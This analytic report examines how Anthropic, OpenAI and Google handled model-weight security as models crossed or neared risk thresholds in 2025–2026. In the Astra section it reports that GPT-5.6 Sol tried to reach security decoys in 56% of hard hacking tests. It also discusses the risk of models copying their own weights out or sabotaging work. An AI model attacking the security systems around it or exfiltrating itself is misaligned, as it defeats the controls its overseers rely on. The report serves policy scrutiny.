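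Rules of this kind would address the collective action problem, because every developer would have to meet them. They would protect weights from states only if regulators required a level of security designed for that purpose. Rules alone would not give companies the help from security agencies that RAND thought SL5 would need, and neither Anthropic's nor Google's policy describes a public programme that provides it.

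Critics doubt how strongly Anthropic has pushed for regulation. GovAI wrote in March that the company's efforts seemed to lag behind what its own argument required. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress later leaked. Nathan Calvin said the bill seemed to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation. The November proposals include a power to block models, which addresses at least part of Calvin's objection.

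Google mainly asks the whole field to adopt its recommended levels. It also aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That could give a government time to help protect the weights, but Google does not ask for such help in its framework.

Anthropic also made the latest change in practice. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company has set up restricted computing clusters that should make its weights harder to steal, and that Amodei said he could delay the next model again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This shows that Anthropic will accept some delay for security. But Anthropic itself decides what progress is satisfactory, and making weights harder to steal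 does not amount to a promise of protection against states.

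## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each decided that certain models needed more than ordinary security, and Google has reported that one of its models might be nearing a CCL. The companies made several of these decisions within weeks of changing, or promising to change, the policies that governed them.

| Decision | Nearest change to the written policy | What the change meant for weight security |
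|---|---|---|
| **22 May 2025:** Anthropic puts Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | Version 2.2, eight days earlier | Excluded the insiders best placed to steal the weights |
| **July 2025:** OpenAI rates ChatGPT agent High in biology | Version 2, three months earlier | Gave High its first list of controls |
| **February 2026:** OpenAI first treats a model as High in cybersecurity | None nearby | None |
| **10 February 2026:** Anthropic judges Claude Opus 4.6 to be below AI R&D-4 | Version 3.0, two weeks later | Removed the threshold |
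| **1 September 2026:** OpenAI names Astra Critical | Rewrite announced two weeks earlier, apparently still unpublished in mid-November | Left Critical without a written standard |
| **October 2026:** Google cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon is approaching two CCLs | Version 3.1, six months earlier | Raised the recommended tier from Level 2 to Level 2+ |
| **November 2026:** Anthropic announces a delay to its next model | Version 3.4, in July | None |

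### Claude Opus 4 and the insider footnote

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protection for any model that the company could not show to be well below its thresholds. Claude Opus 4 was the first such model. The threshold in doubt was CBRN-3, which covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but still had to apply ASL-3 protection.

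Anthropic also had to assess the model again to confirm that it did not need ASL-4. If the model had needed it, the company would have had no security standard to meet, because it had not yet defined one for ASL-4.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced that ASL-3 was in force. The measures it reported included two-person approval for access to the weights.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had put version 2.2 of its policy into effect. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but Anthropic had rewritten the footnote attached to those words. Applied to four imaginary employees, the old and new footnotes give these results:

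| Employee acting against Anthropic | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker with no way into systems that process the weights | In scope | In scope |
| Researcher who can request access to those systems for a limited time | In scope | Out of scope |
| Angry engineer who works on those systems every day | In scope | Out of scope |
| Highly skilled foreign agent with the same access as the engineer | Out of scope | Out of scope |

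The second row matters because Anthropic's non-binding plan of October 2024 intended to remove standing access to the weights and grant temporary access on request. That makes theft harder. But version 2.2 excludes anyone who can request such access, so an engineer moved from standing to temporary access would still be out of scope.

Anthropic justified the change for CBRN-3 by arguing that jailbreaks were a more likely danger than theft and that few employees could steal the weights. The second reason is weak because a small group is also easier to monitor. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic argued that the main danger was sabotage by the model. That reason is better, but AI R&D-4 was not the threshold that had put Opus 4 under ASL-3.

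Ryan Greenblatt criticized Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before it had to meet it, and his criticism is hard to dismiss. Under version 2.1, the company would have had to argue that it was highly protected against its own engineers, except any who were highly skilled agents of a foreign state. Anthropic may have decided that such protection was not worthwhile, or it may have been unable to finish the work before the release. In the changelog, Anthropic gives reasons of the first kind and does not address whether it could have finished in time.

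The policy allowed this timing because it set no minimum interval between a change and a decision that relied on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose a change, and the board could approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then had to publish the new text before it took effect. A rule applying looser wording only to later models would have removed most of the suspicion.

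Outsiders could compare the two versions word for word, but they had far less evidence about the security itself. Anthropic did not need an independent expert to agree that ASL-3 security was in place.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the threshold for AI research

Anthropic's next difficult case concerned AI R&D-4, the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. Anthropic already had the ASL-3 security required for a model at that threshold, but it would also have had to write an argument about the risks from the model's own goals.

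On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous version, Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 in version 3.0. The change did not lower the protection of Opus 4.6, because Anthropic still had to maintain its ASL-3 measures. But Anthropic also dropped the ASL-4 standard in that version, and with it the promise of protection against states. It did so at about the time it was finding the lower research threshold hard to rule out. Readers could examine the sabotage report but could not repeat the subjective judgements behind the decision.

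### OpenAI's first High models

OpenAI's models reached High in biology first. The company warned in June 2025 that its models were getting close, and in July it released ChatGPT agent, which it rated High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI later wrote that its June plans had included deploying "additional security controls", but did not specify there what the controls were or which thieves they should stop.

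Cybersecurity followed quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into systems to find hidden strings of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

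Treating a model as High when in doubt is a sensible precaution. But OpenAI has one set of High controls for all three areas, so the February decision required no weight protection beyond what the July one had already required. Under the framework, OpenAI could have kept the same security against theft from July 2025 until a model approached Critical, while its models became much better at hacking. A step between High and Critical would have required an earlier upgrade.

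OpenAI did not change the framework around either date. Version 2 had come out three months before ChatGPT agent, and it was the only published standard outsiders could use to judge OpenAI's claims. AI Lab Watch had already concluded that "it's impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these" and that the security section lacked accountability.

### Astra and the missing Critical standard

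For Critical models, OpenAI had promised in version 2 to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard, and it had expected to update the framework first. Astra tested both statements in August 2026:

- **7 August:** Unable to rule out Critical cyber capability, OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and extended automated monitoring to all use of the model with tools.
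- **18 August:** OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold while it moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. Its largest planned training run was also waiting.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted that run after putting new safety and security requirements in place.
- **1 September:** It named Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

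OpenAI had announced the rewrite of its framework in August but did not publish it before announcing the Critical rating. When *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that rating, "Preparedness Framework" still linked to OpenAI's page on the April 2025 update. Version 2 stated an expectation about the update, not a firm commitment, so failing to publish it was not clearly a breach. However, the public was left without the standard that was supposed to be used to decide whether development could continue.

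It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework. But the framework required a halt. OpenAI let some Astra work continue and restarted its large run four days before it formally rated the model Critical.

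OpenAI has two possible defences. It may have written a Critical standard internally by 7 August, in which case work that met the standard could continue. Or it could argue that the duty began only with the formal rating on 1 September, by which time it considered its safeguards sufficient. The second defence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule this out. Outsiders cannot check either defence without the standard and its date.

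OpenAI had announced no written standard for protecting the weights, only the unexplained enhancements of 7 August and the isolation and access limits of 18 August. By 1 September, it was describing two routes to severe cyber harm that its safeguards had to cover: malicious people using Astra, and Astra itself taking unauthorised actions. It did not list theft of the weights as a third, although a thief would escape most of the protections described in the same post.

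In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds filters, stricter rules for risky accounts and monitors that can stop a task. Someone who stole the model would face none of these added safeguards and could probably train away the refusals.

The thief would also gain a lot. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

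The second route does cover part of the theft problem, because a model could copy its own weights out of the company. OpenAI set up decoys to see whether models facing very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about how Astra behaves in tests, but it has no bearing on whether an employee or an outside hacker could take the weights.

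OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. These tests would let outsiders check the Critical rating, but they do not require access to the systems that protect the model's weights.

OpenAI has since introduced safety cases and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. In its November account of these processes, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear which decisions the group has to see. The safety cases could fill much of the gap if they covered theft and OpenAI published the relevant parts.

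### Gemini 4 Argon and Google's levels

Google does not appear to have reported a Gemini model at a CCL. It came closest in October 2026, when it said that Gemini 4 Argon might be approaching the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic went further with Opus 4, as did OpenAI with Astra, by saying it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

The difference matters because Google's framework recommends Level 2+ for models that reach either threshold, but sets no security level for a model that is only approaching them. Google may already protect Argon at Level 2+ or higher, since it says its security may commonly exceed the recommendations, but its statement about Argon's capabilities does not commit it to doing so.

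Google also added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals in version 3.1 of its policy, six months before it published its assessment of Argon. This was its last policy change before the report, and it went in the opposite direction from Anthropic's change in May 2025. But if a Gemini model did cross a threshold, outsiders would find it hard to verify that Google's security met the required level, because Google does not have to publish an argument that it does.

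### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. He said the delay was mainly to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it.

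No published tier required the delay. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to maintain its ASL-3 protections but not to reach SL4. The policy's conditional promises to delay apply only to models that can automate research, and Amodei did not base the decision to delay on them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's recent measures "first steps towards voluntarily following" the legislation he proposes, and hopes to formalise them over time. Writing about the delay, he says that the next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic therefore had some standard in mind, but he does not define it or cite a RAND level in that passage.

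Anthropic paired the delay with several changes to its security:

- It set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments.
- It is replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This could reduce the number of suppliers through which an intruder might get in.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, as Mathur reports.

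The clusters are also meant to protect the company's designs and methods, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. This goes beyond most published tiers, which focus on model weights.

Anthropic chose a good time to build the defences. The new model's weights do not exist until training begins, so nobody can steal them during the delay. In May 2025, by contrast, the company narrowed its standard shortly before release, when the weights already existed.

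The delay may still be too short for Anthropic to finish its planned security work. Its deadline for "leveling up" its ordinary defences is 1 July 2027, so if pretraining starts in January, the new weights could exist for about five months before then. Anthropic might finish early, or the restricted clusters might protect the model well enough without those upgrades.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. This is a real difficulty. The post also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November. That doesn't count against the delay as a security measure, since holding back those models would not have protected the weights of the next one.

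The same post mentions better evidence than the essay, the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic had already said in the prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", partly to harden its weights against theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, but the statement does not show how much safer the weights became.

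Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders it promised access similar to an employee's. They could check the new training date against internal plans and perhaps inspect the clusters. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that AI companies are providing the full access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Some of the most valuable intellectual property is on the systems that hold the weights, so a company has more reason to restrict evaluators there than almost anywhere else.
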